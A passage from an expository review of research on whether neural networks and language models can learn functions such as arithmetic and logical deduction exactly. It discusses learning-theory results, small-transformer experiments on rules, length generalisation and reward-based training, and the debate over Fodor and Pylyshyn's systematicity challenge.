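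Even with suitable examples, the training method can make a function hard to learn exactly. Developers train networks by gradient descent, adjusting the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. For language models, this is normally the cross-entropy loss described earlier. With a linear classifier, gradient descent on this loss slowly approaches the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. In simulations by György and colleagues, training took very long to produce a classifier that compared numbers exactly, even when the examples were known to be sufficient. They also report a 2023 finding by Guy Van den Broeck that a transformer whose weights solve a logic problem exactly can lose that solution when trained further on the same problem.

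### Chosen examples

The limits above hold for random examples. A teacher who knows the target function needs far fewer, because she can choose examples that rule out the alternatives. György and colleagues prove that for any linear classifier on strings of d bits, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples is enough for a maximum-margin learner to match it on every input. Learning to compare two 16-bit numbers therefore takes at most 66 well-chosen examples, whereas random sampling requires tens of thousands. The useful examples are borderline cases, such as equal pairs and pairs in which the right-hand number is larger by one.

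A learner that can ask questions, like those in Angluin's work, needs even less to tell the two comparisons apart. It only has to ask for the label of (7, 7).

Such a set of examples, called a teaching set, has to suit both the target function and the learner. György and colleagues expect that a multilayer perceptron trained on the same 66 examples would do very badly, because its symmetries would allow too many other functions to fit them. More powerful learners need larger teaching sets, and finding the smallest one may not be feasible. The developer of a language model also controls only part of the training data, because the model has to learn the language as well. Still, given this result, the theorems are a strong argument against hoping that more random data will remove the last errors, but a much weaker argument against training in general.

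György and colleagues consider the objection that existing methods are working. Developers find a benchmark on which a model fails, add data and retrain it, and this cycle has produced advances that were hard to imagine a decade ago. György and colleagues concede that the cycle might eventually amount to assembling a teaching set, or might remove the embarrassing mistakes until models are coherent for most practical purposes. But they argue that unlikely mistakes become a safety concern as society gives models more freedom to act, because even a rare error is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic. They add that naming exactness as the goal would speed up progress even if developers kept their present methods.

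This answer is a reason to want exactness, but it doesn't show that present methods won't achieve it. The theorems can't show that either, because they assume random sampling, and a developer who adds data where a model fails is no longer sampling at random. The harder problem for the optimistic view is knowing when a model has learned the function exactly. Someone could test a small network on all 4.29 billion pairs of 16-bit numbers, but there are about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, too many to test. György and colleagues suggest proving properties of the network instead, or designing networks that make such proofs easier.

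### A function built to defeat every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues from computability, rather than from the number of examples, that no language model can match every computable function, no matter how developers train it.

The argument is a diagonal one, like the one Georg Cantor used to show that no list contains all the real numbers. We number all the models 0, 1, 2 and so on, number all the possible prompts in the same way, and define a function f whose answer to prompt k differs from the answers of models 0 to k. Each model is therefore wrong about f on the prompt with its own number and on every later prompt. Model 5, for example, is wrong from prompt 5 onwards. Yet f is computable, as long as some program can generate the list of models and every model on it always produces an answer. To find f's answer to prompt k, a computer runs models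 0 to k on that prompt and picks the first string that none of them produced.

The proof is sound, but f is constructed specifically to disagree with every model on the list. A program for column addition could be on the list too, and it would get f wrong from some prompt onwards while still adding perfectly. So the proof shows that every such list has some function all its members get wrong, but not that they all get addition wrong, or the tax due on an income. The argument does rule out a literal version of Schlangen's universal approximator, since no model that always answers could compute every computable function on request.

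### Learning one instruction at a time

Some theorems guarantee that a network can learn a function exactly from examples. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis gave several in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2025). They train a network on the individual instructions of an algorithm, rather than on sums and their answers, and then run it repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input.

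The guarantee depends on a theory of very wide networks. As the layers of a network grow towards infinite width, the average result of training approaches an explicit formula called the neural tangent kernel predictor. Mathematicians can use this formula to calculate what the trained system will output on inputs it has never seen. If the output for each bit is on the correct side of a cut-off, rounding after every instruction makes it exact, as with the statistician's formula, so small errors never build up.

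These networks take inputs of a fixed size. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. Every node runs the same trained local model, exchanges messages with its neighbours and runs the model again. Because the nodes share one model, the number of instructions to learn stays constant or grows only slowly with the size of the graph.

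In one of their illustrations, two linked nodes each hold a bit and must compute whether both bits are 1. The instructions are templates that pair a pattern of bits with an output. In the first round, a template makes each node copy its bit into a message slot reserved for it. The nodes then exchange messages, so each has both bits. In the next round, another template matches if both slots contain a 1, and the node records the result. In larger graphs, every node needs a slot that no nearby node writes to. If no node has more than D neighbours, D² + 1 slots are enough, so ten are enough for D = 3.

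Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues prove that this system can learn to execute any algorithm in which nodes compute locally and send messages to their neighbours, provided the algorithm uses bounded memory and no node has more than D neighbours. Examples include breadth-first search and the Bellman–Ford method for finding shortest paths. The required training set grows in proportion to the size of the nodes' memory and messages, and with the square of D. The guarantee holds with probability as close to 1 as desired if the system averages over enough separately trained networks.

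The theorem's assumptions are demanding. It applies to infinitely wide networks with a fixed input encoding that keeps different bit patterns from interfering with one another. Most importantly, someone must break the algorithm into templates before training. The result therefore shows that gradient descent can produce a component that executes known instructions without error. But a language model has to find the instructions in text that mostly records questions and answers, and its inputs are not already arranged in blocks.

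### From recorded steps to a verified machine

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) leave more for the learner to discover. They cite Gold's 1967 theorem that no learner can identify every computable function from pairs of inputs and outputs, even if it can choose the inputs and revise its guess forever. Like the argument of Xu and colleagues, the theorem concerns the class of computable functions as a whole, so it doesn't show that addition can't be learned. But Papazov and colleagues take it as a reason to train on something richer than answers.

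A learner can learn from records of an expert program's behaviour. The program works on a grid of symbols, and the record shows the symbol it read at each step, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved, but not its internal state. Such records avoid the obstacle in Gold's theorem, because the learner can run any candidate program alongside the record and discard it at the first step that differs. If the learner had only the final answer, it might wait forever for a candidate that never finishes. But these records do not make learning efficient. Papazov and Flammarion proved in 2025 that no method can learn every such program from a reasonably small number of short records.

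The network that learns from these records is small. Its state is a list of numbers, and each symbol it reads selects a table of weights that transforms the state and determines what to write and where to move. Papazov and colleagues trained it on binary and decimal addition and multiplication, and on a universal interpreter, a program that runs any other program written on the grid. For binary addition, they used 25 records of adding numbers with at most three digits each.

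The best of these networks stayed correct on inputs far longer than any in training. However, Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take two such programs and calculate a length such that, if the programs agree on every input up to that length, they agree on all inputs. They therefore extract a discrete machine from the network and prove properties of that machine.

In one method, the researchers run the network on random inputs, group together states that lie close to each other, and treat each group as one state of an ordinary finite machine. They halve the distance that counts as close and start again if the groups lead to contradictory transitions. Another version of the network stores probabilities for its next state, so they take the most probable option each time. They then match the states of the extracted machine to the stages of the school method (or of the interpreter),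 check that every permitted step preserves the match, and conclude by induction that the two agree on inputs of any length. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, generated the eight proofs. The researchers verified the arguments, and separate programs check the finite lists of transitions.

One of the extracted machines is an interpreter that can run every binary Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer program) on every non-empty binary input. The smallest network that learned it had 4,335 adjustable values and was trained on 75 records of five programs. For the extracted machines, exact learning in the full sense is therefore established on an infinite domain.

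The proofs do not cover the networks themselves without further assumptions. For the version that stores probabilities, Papazov and colleagues assume that at every step of every valid run, however long, the network's state stays within a small distance ε of the vector for the correct discrete state. If μ is the smallest lead that the correct action has over any other, and ρ is the largest rounding error in a score, then the network always acts correctly when

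μ > ε + 2ρ

Measurements support this assumption but do not prove it. Someone who needs a guarantee can run the extracted machine instead of the network.

Their experiments also show that a learner's preferences can lead it to handle longer inputs correctly even when the training examples don't determine the answer. Papazov and colleagues constructed faulty machines for binary addition and multiplication that reproduce every record within the training lengths but stop too early on longer inputs. The training examples therefore can't distinguish the faulty machines from the correct ones, as in the proof of György and colleagues. The faulty machines are only slightly larger than the correct ones, with 14 states instead of 11 for addition and 38 instead of 32 for multiplication. Some of the networks had ample room for the faulty machines, yet in each set of runs with these larger networks, five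 out of six configurations passed the longest tests.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.2. The same networks would presumably have failed if the faulty machine had been the target. Gradient descent seems to favour the rule that keeps working, but Papazov and colleagues leave open why and how reliably it does so.

The network is still very different from a language model. It had a complete record of correct steps from a hand-written program, whereas most text omits the steps or contains mistakes in them. It also has an unlimited grid to work on and a design suited to tracking states, which is difficult for standard transformers, according to earlier work that Papazov and colleagues cite. A language model that writes out its intermediate steps is slightly closer to this arrangement because the text serves as its grid.

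### Two proposals about exactness and approximation

These theorems cover particular tasks and learners. Two other works from 2026 try to describe in general how approximation relates to exactness, and they differ on where exactness is found.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) claim in *Exactness at Inference* that a system can generalise outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. By this they mean that the representation's parts and operations correspond to those of the process for every admissible input. In their view, a search that relies on approximation may find the representation, as long as the mechanism that produces the final answer uses no approximation.

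Their clearest evidence comes from networks whose units are flat up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line, so the networks can represent only functions made of straight pieces. If one learns x² from values between −3 and 3, it continues beyond 3 along a line close to 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. The same type of network can learn |x|, which consists of two straight pieces, and continue it almost perfectly at any distance. But being able to represent the target isn't enough. Such a network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if its training data include only three, it won't produce the other forty-seven.

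Rocha and colleagues also explain why approximate steps are risky in long computations. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.0001 and at worst doubles the error it receives. After 20 steps the bound on the total error is about 105, whereas exact steps would have an error of zero. They add that in a system with several components, a result inherits the limits of every fitted component on the path that leads to it and of no others. For instance, a network that only suggests which formula to try next does not affect how accurately the chosen formula computes.

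In another experiment, Rocha and colleagues tested whether a system can identify which of its answers are correct. The target was sin(x² + y²), and the 1,200 training points lay between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin. The test points lay farther out, at distances of up to 4. Because a sine repeats, the formula takes the same value at a distance of 2.7 as at about 1.003, which is inside the training range. The training data and the formula together therefore determine the answer for 56.3 per cent of the distant points. A program that searches through formulas recovered the correct one and was accurate on those points to within 10⁻¹⁵. A group of six neural networks had large errors there, and a detector that flags points far from the training data would have rejected all of them. However, the search program had the sine function among its building blocks. When the researchers removed it, the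 program returned a wrong formula without any warning, although the remaining error on the training data would have revealed the problem to anyone who checked.

The criterion works well for smooth curves on an unlimited range but is less convincing for discrete tasks. Rocha and colleagues maintain that a fitted network does not become exact when a cut-off turns its output into a definite label. Yet the system of Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues, which consists of fitted networks followed by a cut-off, provably executes each instruction correctly. Rocha and colleagues could answer that such a system has become structurally equivalent to the algorithm. But if a network counts as structurally equivalent because it behaves correctly on every input, the criterion can no longer be used to predict which networks will behave correctly.

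Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, define exactness by what a machine can prove. They say a machine learns a function if each value it returns can be derived in a formal system from axioms, definitions and recorded data. They do not allow general assumptions about the data, such as the usual one that examples are drawn independently from a single distribution. A machine learns a true probability only if its estimates converge to that probability and the machine can derive that they will. They call a machine whose estimates converge without such a derivation a lucky guesser.

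From this, Kim and Kang argue that if an ideal machine with unlimited time and memory could not learn a target precisely from endless examples, then no real machine can approximate it with an error below some bound. They use "approximate" in a special sense: a machine approximates a target within δ only if there is a derivation that its error is less than δ. The claim therefore need not contradict everyday experience with neural networks. They compare the case to an uncomputable number. A machine may print a fraction that happens to lie very close to the number, but beyond a certain precision no machine can establish that the fraction is that close.

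The theorem therefore does not rule out approximation in the ordinary sense of the word. A network can be close to a function that no machine could learn exactly, but the examples alone cannot prove that it is close. This is a reasonable warning about reliability, since the guarantees of statistical learning do depend on an assumption that no finite set of examples can confirm. But engineers accept such assumptions whenever they estimate a failure rate from tests, and rejecting them all would rule out much more than language models.

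For arithmetic, requiring a derivation adds very little. Every correct sum can be derived from the axioms and definitions of arithmetic, so a machine meets Kim and Kang's definition whenever all its outputs are right. The clerk's complete table would meet it on its limited domain, and so would column addition. Kim and Kang's proposal is therefore about whether the outputs are always right, while Rocha and colleagues ask about the mechanism that produces them.

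Kim and Kang give the probability of a sentence in a finite, idealised body of text as an example of something a machine can learn precisely. They offer this as a clue to why language models succeed, but not as a proof. In this example, the machine is again learning what people write, including their mistakes.

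## Experiments with small models trained from scratch

Papazov and colleagues' networks often favoured the rule that keeps working for longer inputs, but the theorems don't predict when an ordinary transformer will do the same. To find out, researchers train small transformers from random weights on data they generate themselves. They know the target function and every training example, so they can be sure that a test input is new. Nobody can be sure of this for a large language model, because its training text is too large to search for everything that resembles a given question.

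These experiments are limited because the models are very different from large ones. They learn one narrow task from clean data, and most are never trained on ordinary sentences. A large model may succeed where a small one fails, and a small model's success doesn't show that training on human text produces the same ability. The experiments are most useful against claims that transformers can never do something, since a single clear success refutes such a claim.

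### A rule with a missing entry

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tests the claim that transformers can only interpolate between cases they have seen, using a task where interpolation gives the wrong answer.

The task uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all change at once according to a fixed rule. Gray's rows have 101 cells, with the two ends joined. Under Rule 150, a cell's next value is the XOR of its current value and those of its two neighbours, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1 and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, so an eight-entry table contains the whole rule. Gray hides one entry by leaving the model's prediction out of the loss wherever that pattern occurs, so the model never receives the correct output for it.

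Suppose the hidden pattern is 010, whose correct output is 1. The table below sorts the patterns by how many cells differ from it.

| Cells that differ from 010 | Patterns | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None (hidden) | 010 | 1 |
| One | 000, 011, 110 | 0 |
| Two | 001, 100, 111 | 1 |
| Three | 101 | 0 |

Changing a single cell always changes the output, so the three most similar patterns all give the wrong answer. Imagine a predictor that lets the seven known patterns vote, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ for patterns that differ in one, two and three cells. The votes for 1 minus the votes for 0 come to

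3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃

If closer patterns count at least as much as distant ones, this is never above zero, so the vote never favours the right answer. Gray proves similar results for several standard statistical methods, whichever entry is hidden.

The hidden output still affects the loss indirectly, because the model has to predict four steps in a row using its own earlier predictions. Take the cells 0001000, with zeros on either side. The next row should be 0011100, where the middle 1 comes from the hidden entry for 010. A model that wrongly predicts 0 there gets 0010100. One step later the middle cell should be 1, because its true pattern is now 111, but the model works from 101 and predicts 0. The pattern 111 isn't hidden, so this second mistake counts towards the loss. Training can correct it by changing the model's output for 010.

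So the visible data determine the missing entry. Gray confirmed this by treating the hidden outputs as unknowns in a system of equations. A single step gave no information about the hidden outputs, but two steps gave about 31 equations for 12.5 unknowns on average, and these had exactly one solution in every sample. The result is more modest than the title suggests, because the model had enough evidence to work out the entry and had seen the rest of the rule. But nobody designed the network to solve such equations, and ordinary gradient descent had to find the solution.

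It often didn't. Gray counts a run as a success if the model gets at least 70 per cent of the hidden cases right. Rule D, the other rule in the table below, combines XOR with AND and OR and takes five cells as input, so it has 32 entries.

| Rule | Entries hidden | Training | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | Four steps, passing on probabilities | 10 of 10 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | Four steps, rounding to 0 or 1 each time | 1 of 10 |
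| Rule D | 8 of 32 | One step | 0 of 10 |
| Rule 150 | 1 of 8 | Four steps, 50 passes through the data | 8 of 80 |
| Rule 150 | 1 of 8 | Four steps, 220 passes, for the six patterns that had always failed | 47 of 60 |

Passing on probabilities helps because training can then trace a late error smoothly back through every step. With only one step, the model scored 63.1 per cent on Rule D's hidden cases, about what it would get by always giving their most common output. Success on Rule D also depended on how many entries were hidden. Every run succeeded with 14 hidden, and none did with 16. For pure XOR, accuracy on the hidden entry stayed near zero until the model got about 85 per cent of the visible cases right, and then rose sharply. Gray's explanation is that while the visible predictions are still poor, the extra errors caused by the hidden entry can't be distinguished from the others.

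The proof that similarity gives the wrong answer applies only to pure XOR, but the models succeeded reliably only on Rule D. So the case against interpolation depends on the XOR experiment, where success was less reliable. The XOR results refute the claim that models cannot learn a rule, but they give little reason to expect that a given model will learn a given rule.

Gray also examined two networks that always got the hidden XOR entry right. A formula fitted to their outputs had large terms that multiply cells together, as XOR requires. Because the formula has eight coefficients, it could match any table of eight entries, so the fit confirms which function the networks compute but doesn't show how they compute it. Other checks reveal slightly more about how. Gray could not read the XOR value from the networks' internal numbers after the first of their two layers, but could read it perfectly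 after the second. Disabling either layer ruined their accuracy on the hidden entry.

In a second experiment, Gray tested new combinations of familiar operations. The model received five whole numbers connected by two unnamed operations, and had to identify the operations and apply them again. The seven possible operations formed 49 ordered pairs. Gray left each pair out of training in turn, while keeping both of its operations in other pairs. On average, the models solved 41.8 per cent of problems with the missing pair, compared with 4.3 per cent for the best similarity-based method. They solved 88 to 94 per cent of problems with familiar pairs.

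A simple program that estimated a table for each operation from the same training examples, and then tried every pair, scored at least 99 per cent on the seven missing pairs for which Gray reports its results. The transformers clearly used some knowledge of the separate operations, since interpolation did much worse than they did. But knowing the operations is enough to combine them in any order, and the models did much worse on the one pair they had not practised.

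All of these results come from a single-author preprint on networks with two encoder layers. Gray says that the work proves only what the architecture can do, and that any particular language model may not do the same.

### Logic puzzles from two sources

In the automaton, two steps of visible data ruled out every wrong value for the hidden entry. Training data for deduction are usually consistent with some wrong functions, as Zhang, Li and colleagues showed in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2023). Their puzzles consist of facts, rules and a question. For example, a puzzle might include the fact that someone is frail and the rules "if frail then grumpy" and "if wrong and frail then impartial". If the question is whether the person is grumpy, the answer is yes. If it is whether the person is impartial, the answer is no, because nothing establishes "wrong". The words are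 drawn at random, so their meanings don't help.

The researchers made puzzles in two ways. In the rule-first method, a program draws facts and rules at random and then works out what follows. In the answer-first method, it decides which words are true and then draws facts and rules that agree with those choices. Both methods cover the whole range of puzzles, and the correct answer to a puzzle doesn't depend on how it was made. But the two methods produce the puzzles with different frequencies. With the rule-first method, a word that appears as the conclusion of many rules is more likely to be true, so counting those rules gives a fair guess without deduction. With the answer-first method, the same count can mean something else.

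György and colleagues describe a transformer trained on puzzles from one source. It was almost perfect on new puzzles from that source but no better than chance on puzzles from another. The network was large enough to represent the correct function, but training had instead produced a shortcut that worked on nearly all puzzles from the first source.

György and colleagues then repeated the experiment with written reasoning steps added. They trained a ten-layer transformer on rule-first puzzles, generating new puzzles throughout training instead of using a fixed set. In one version, the model had to answer immediately. In the other, the training text also included a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before the answer. Each chain started with the known facts, then repeatedly applied a rule whose conditions they met and added its conclusion to the list, until it reached the word in the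 question or ran out of rules. For the example above, the text would start with "frail", use the first rule to add "grumpy", and end with yes.

With the written steps, the model scored 1.0 on 2,048 new rule-first puzzles and 0.999 on the same number of answer-first puzzles, which it had not trained on. The version without steps did much worse on both. A single step is a much simpler function than the whole deduction and is the same however the puzzle was made, so a model that learns it has less need for shortcuts about whole puzzles.

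A score of 0.999 on 2,048 puzzles means about two wrong answers, so the result is near-perfect but not exact. The perfect score doesn't establish exactness either, because a model with a true error rate of one in a thousand would still answer 2,048 random puzzles without a mistake about 13 per cent of the time. The puzzles were also fairly small in both training and testing, with at most 20 words, 40 rules and six rounds of deduction.

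### Inputs longer than any in training

Transformers have done worse on longer inputs. According to György and colleagues, two groups that trained transformers on addition and multiplication in 2024 made large advances, but neither achieved perfect length generalisation, even after simplifying the task and adapting the method to it. Gray accepts that transformers fail at this but attributes the failure to a difficulty specific to length, such as how the network encodes positions. On this view, the failures don't show that transformers can't learn rules.

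But transformers do generalise to longer inputs on some tasks. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues proposed an explanation in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023). They described a small programming language, RASP-L, whose operations correspond to computations that a transformer's layers can easily learn. They conjectured that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

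Copying illustrates the idea. If every symbol in a string is different, a short program can copy a string of any length by repeatedly finding the last symbol it wrote in the original and writing the one that follows. If symbols repeat, this program fails, because the last symbol written may appear in several places, followed by different symbols. A person would see the two tasks as practically the same. Transformers generalise to longer strings when every symbol is different but do poorly when symbols repeat, as the conjecture predicts.

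Addition is hard for a similar reason. In 457 + 543, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that passes through every column from the last. A model that writes the answer from left to right has to work out all the carries before it writes anything. If it writes the units first, each digit depends only on one column and one carry. The model must also match the digits of the two numbers, which is easier if each digit has a label marking its column. Zhou and colleagues found that changes of this kind helped models with longer sums. They make the procedure easier for a transformer to learn without changing the function.

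Huang, Yang and colleagues proved part of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024). They consider an idealised learner that selects the simplest transformer, by a particular measure, from all those that fit the training data. For a certain class of functions, which includes copying without repeated symbols, this learner becomes correct at every length once its training inputs are long enough. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent selects transformers in the same way, though the paper's experiments largely agreed with its predictions.

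Failure on longer inputs is weak evidence that a network memorized its training examples, because it may have learned a procedure that is general in some respects but tied to the positions it trained on, like a pupil who learned column addition on a form with three columns. The outputs are wrong in either case, so the distinction matters mainly to someone who wants to repair the model.

### Rewards for the final answer alone

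György and colleagues gave their model every reasoning step. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask whether rewarding a model only for correct final answers can teach it a general procedure.

Their task involves two separate chains of points. The model receives the links in both chains, in any order, and a starting point on one chain, and must name the last point of that chain. It may write down other points first, and the attempt ends when it names the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 if that last point is on the correct chain and 0 otherwise, regardless of which points it wrote before.

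Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer in a single step for all chain lengths, so it must write intermediate points. With these, a one-layer transformer can succeed either by following the links one at a time or by wandering back and forth along the right chain for a very long time. Both methods earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the direct route.

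Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training nevertheless leads to the direct route if enough of the training examples start close to the end of a chain. The training time grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. If all examples start far from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes until training has run for a time exponential in the chain's length.

A rough calculation shows why the reward gives the model almost no guidance when it starts far from the end. Suppose that at each step a model early in training has a 10 per cent chance of jumping to a random place, after which it is equally likely to reach either end, and otherwise moves forward. If it starts two steps from the end, it avoids a jump 81 per cent of the time and gives the right answer 90.5 per cent of the time. If it starts 200 steps away, it almost certainly jumps and is right half the time. If training lowers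 the chance of a jump to 9 per cent, the success rate rises to 91.4 per cent from two steps away, but by less than a millionth of a percentage point from 200 steps away.

Once a model has learned from the short cases to follow the next link, it can repeat that step from any starting point. This differs slightly from length generalisation as defined earlier, because the number of steps the model must take grows while the number of links listed in the input stays the same.

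The guarantee is also weaker than exactness. After enough training, each step is correct with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε can be as small as desired but isn't zero. If the probability of getting a step wrong is 0.001, the model completes 100 steps without an error about 90 per cent of the time, and 1,000 steps about 37 per cent. The model follows a general rule but still gives some wrong answers, like the person who drops a carry.

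The proof covers a one-layer network with a simplified form of attention that already slightly prefers moving forward. To see whether the effect carries over, Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small released language model, on systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. They tested it on problems of difficulty 15 after three kinds of training:

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
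|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| An even mixture from 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| An even mixture from 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model in the last row did well on problems harder than any in this stage of its training, and far better than the model trained only on problems of the tested difficulty. Training on very easy problems alone didn't work either. The theorem predicts almost no progress without easy examples. This experiment shows a large gap in accuracy, which is better evidence that easy examples help than that models make almost no progress without them.

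On a version of the task with a single chain of variables, the researchers used a language model to check 100 of the trained model's correct solutions. It classified 98 of them as tracing the chain back to a known value and then calculating forwards. This is good evidence that the trained model used a general procedure to reach its correct answers, but it doesn't show how the model reached its incorrect ones.

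### Orbits without gravity

Ran-Milo and colleagues could read the procedure in the steps the model wrote. When a model gives only predictions, good results can hide the fact that it hasn't learned the rule a scientist would look for. For example, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer to predict a simulated planet's next position from its earlier ones. It did this very accurately, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

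Newton explained such orbits with a single law. The force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

To test whether the model relied on forces, the researchers trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. A model that already relied on forces should need few examples to learn this, but this model's predictions were poor. The researchers then searched for a formula that described the predictions. They got a different one for each sample of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. They concluded that the model had learned rules of thumb suited to particular cases.

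The experiment is strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't imply knowledge of the underlying law. It is weaker evidence that the model had no general rule for the task it was trained on. A planet subject only to its star's gravity moves along an ellipse, and Kepler described this motion decades before Newton explained it. Anyone who works out the ellipse from a few past positions can continue the orbit without knowing about forces. A model that did this would fail the force test but still compute the next position by a general procedure.

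The changing formulas count against this charitable reading, but they describe the model after its extra training, so they may partly reflect how it learned from the force examples. Even so, the experiment shows that a model's success at predicting orbits doesn't guarantee success on a new problem, such as calculating the force on a spacecraft.

### Ann introduced Bill to Claire

For language, the corresponding question is whether a model has the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn saw in minds. Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a theory of the mind should explain why.

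A theory based on symbols can readily explain this. It represents the first sentence as I(a, b, c), where I stands for "introduced" and the letters stand for the three people. Any system that builds the sentence from these parts can also build I(b, c, a), unless a special restriction prevents it, and that restriction would need a reason. A neural network needn't represent Ann, Bill and the act of introducing as separate parts, so it could in principle learn one sentence without the other.

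Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically. They thought such a network would be an implementation of a symbolic system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program. Their complaint was that the theory of networks doesn't explain why minds are always systematic. A network might happen to store a list of every sentence in a small language, but that wouldn't explain why the list was complete. Paul Smolensky, one of their main opponents, agreed that networks needed something extra to explain systematicity and proposed a way to combine parts and their roles mathematically.

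Experiments can address this challenge about explanation. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A tiny language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker knows what the 20 words mean and how to combine them, while another has learned the 100 sentences separately by heart. Both understand the same 100 sentences. But if we teach both speakers one new sentence that contains a new name, only the first can use that name with the other nine predicates.

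Lake and Baroni used a test of this kind in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023). They invented small languages in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means that the preceding disc appears three times, then "fep blicket" means three red discs. The network, an ordinary transformer, received example phrases with their meanings, followed by a new phrase to interpret. Each training item came from a different language, so the network had to infer what the words meant from the examples provided, not from earlier items. Lake and Baroni call this method meta-learning.

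In the main test, the language had three operations. "Thrice" repeats a disc three times, "surround" puts one disc on either side of another, and "after" swaps the order of two groups. The model saw nonsense words instead of these names. One colour word appeared in the examples only on its own, and the new phrase combined it with one or more operations. Lake and Baroni gave the same task to people, who had no practice with other invented languages. People gave the exact answer about four times out of five, and a version of the network trained partly on human responses did about as well. Another version, trained only on the correct interpretations, appeared to be perfectly systematic. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

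Russin and colleagues are sympathetic to this approach. They argue that meta-learning gives networks a new way to reproduce the behaviour people associate with combining parts, and that training large language models may work similarly. Goodale and Mascarenhas reject Lake and Baroni's conclusion. They object that the experiment concerns only behaviour, and show that the behaviour isn't systematic either.

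They tested the version that had seemed perfect on 100 newly generated phrases in the same test language, trying each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

Let H be the colour word that appeared only on its own, and A another colour word. The network could interpret "H surround H after H thrice", one of Lake and Baroni's own test phrases, but it often failed on "A surround H after H thrice", which has the same structure. The correct answer for the second phrase is three H discs followed by A, H, A, and the network produced it in 46 per cent of cases. The figure was 70 per cent when the researchers also accepted a second possible reading.

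Lake suggested to them that the fixed order of the examples might be responsible. Shuffling the examples raised these figures to 64 and 86 per cent. This answers part of the criticism, but it also shows that accuracy depended on the order of the examples, which has no bearing on what the words mean. Accuracy also varied with the choice of colour. With shuffled examples, it was 76 per cent on this phrase when H was red and 41 per cent when H was yellow.

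The clearest failure came when Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the meaning of "thrice". The network could learn from the examples that a word means "repeat n times" for any n from two to eight, though it became less accurate as n rose. It could not learn "repeat nine times" or "repeat once", which leaves the disc as it is. In Lake and Baroni's training languages, every operation had produced between two and eight discs.

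On its own, the failure at nine might be another case of poor length generalisation. The network couldn't even copy a result of nine discs that was among its examples, so writing out nine discs may have been part of the difficulty. But difficulty with long outputs can't explain the failure at one. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new network on languages whose operations never produced exactly four discs. It was then unreliable at repeating a disc four times, even though it had practised with three and five. Since the network failed even to interpolate between neighbouring cases, a general rule for "repeat n times" is very unlikely to explain its successes.

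Both articles go further than their evidence. Lake and Baroni inferred systematicity from a few phrases. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that current networks with general-purpose architectures neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity, but they tested only one small type of network, trained on a narrow range of data. They do mention GPT-4, a much larger model from 2023, which scored 58 per cent on the original task, according to Lake and Baroni. That is a poor result, but it is weak evidence about networks trained since.

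A defender of the network could treat its errors, like people's, as slips in performance that hide a systematic competence. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that the version they tested was supposed to represent that competence, without human-like slips. They did not test people on their new phrases, but they strongly suspect that people would cope. In particular, they expect that someone who had seen words for "three times" and "five times" would have no trouble with "four times". Lake and Baroni did not test their participants on this either, so people and the network have yet to be compared directly on it.

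## What is found inside networks that compute

Goodale and Mascarenhas judged their network by its answers. To find out how a network reaches its answers, researchers can record every number it computes on the way, change some of them and rerun the rest of the computation.

### Reading activations and altering them

A transformer passes a list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's, and a block of neurons, simple units like those in Cybenko's networks, processes each position separately. A neuron's activation is the number it produces on a given input. A circuit is a set of heads and neurons that together carry out an identifiable computation.

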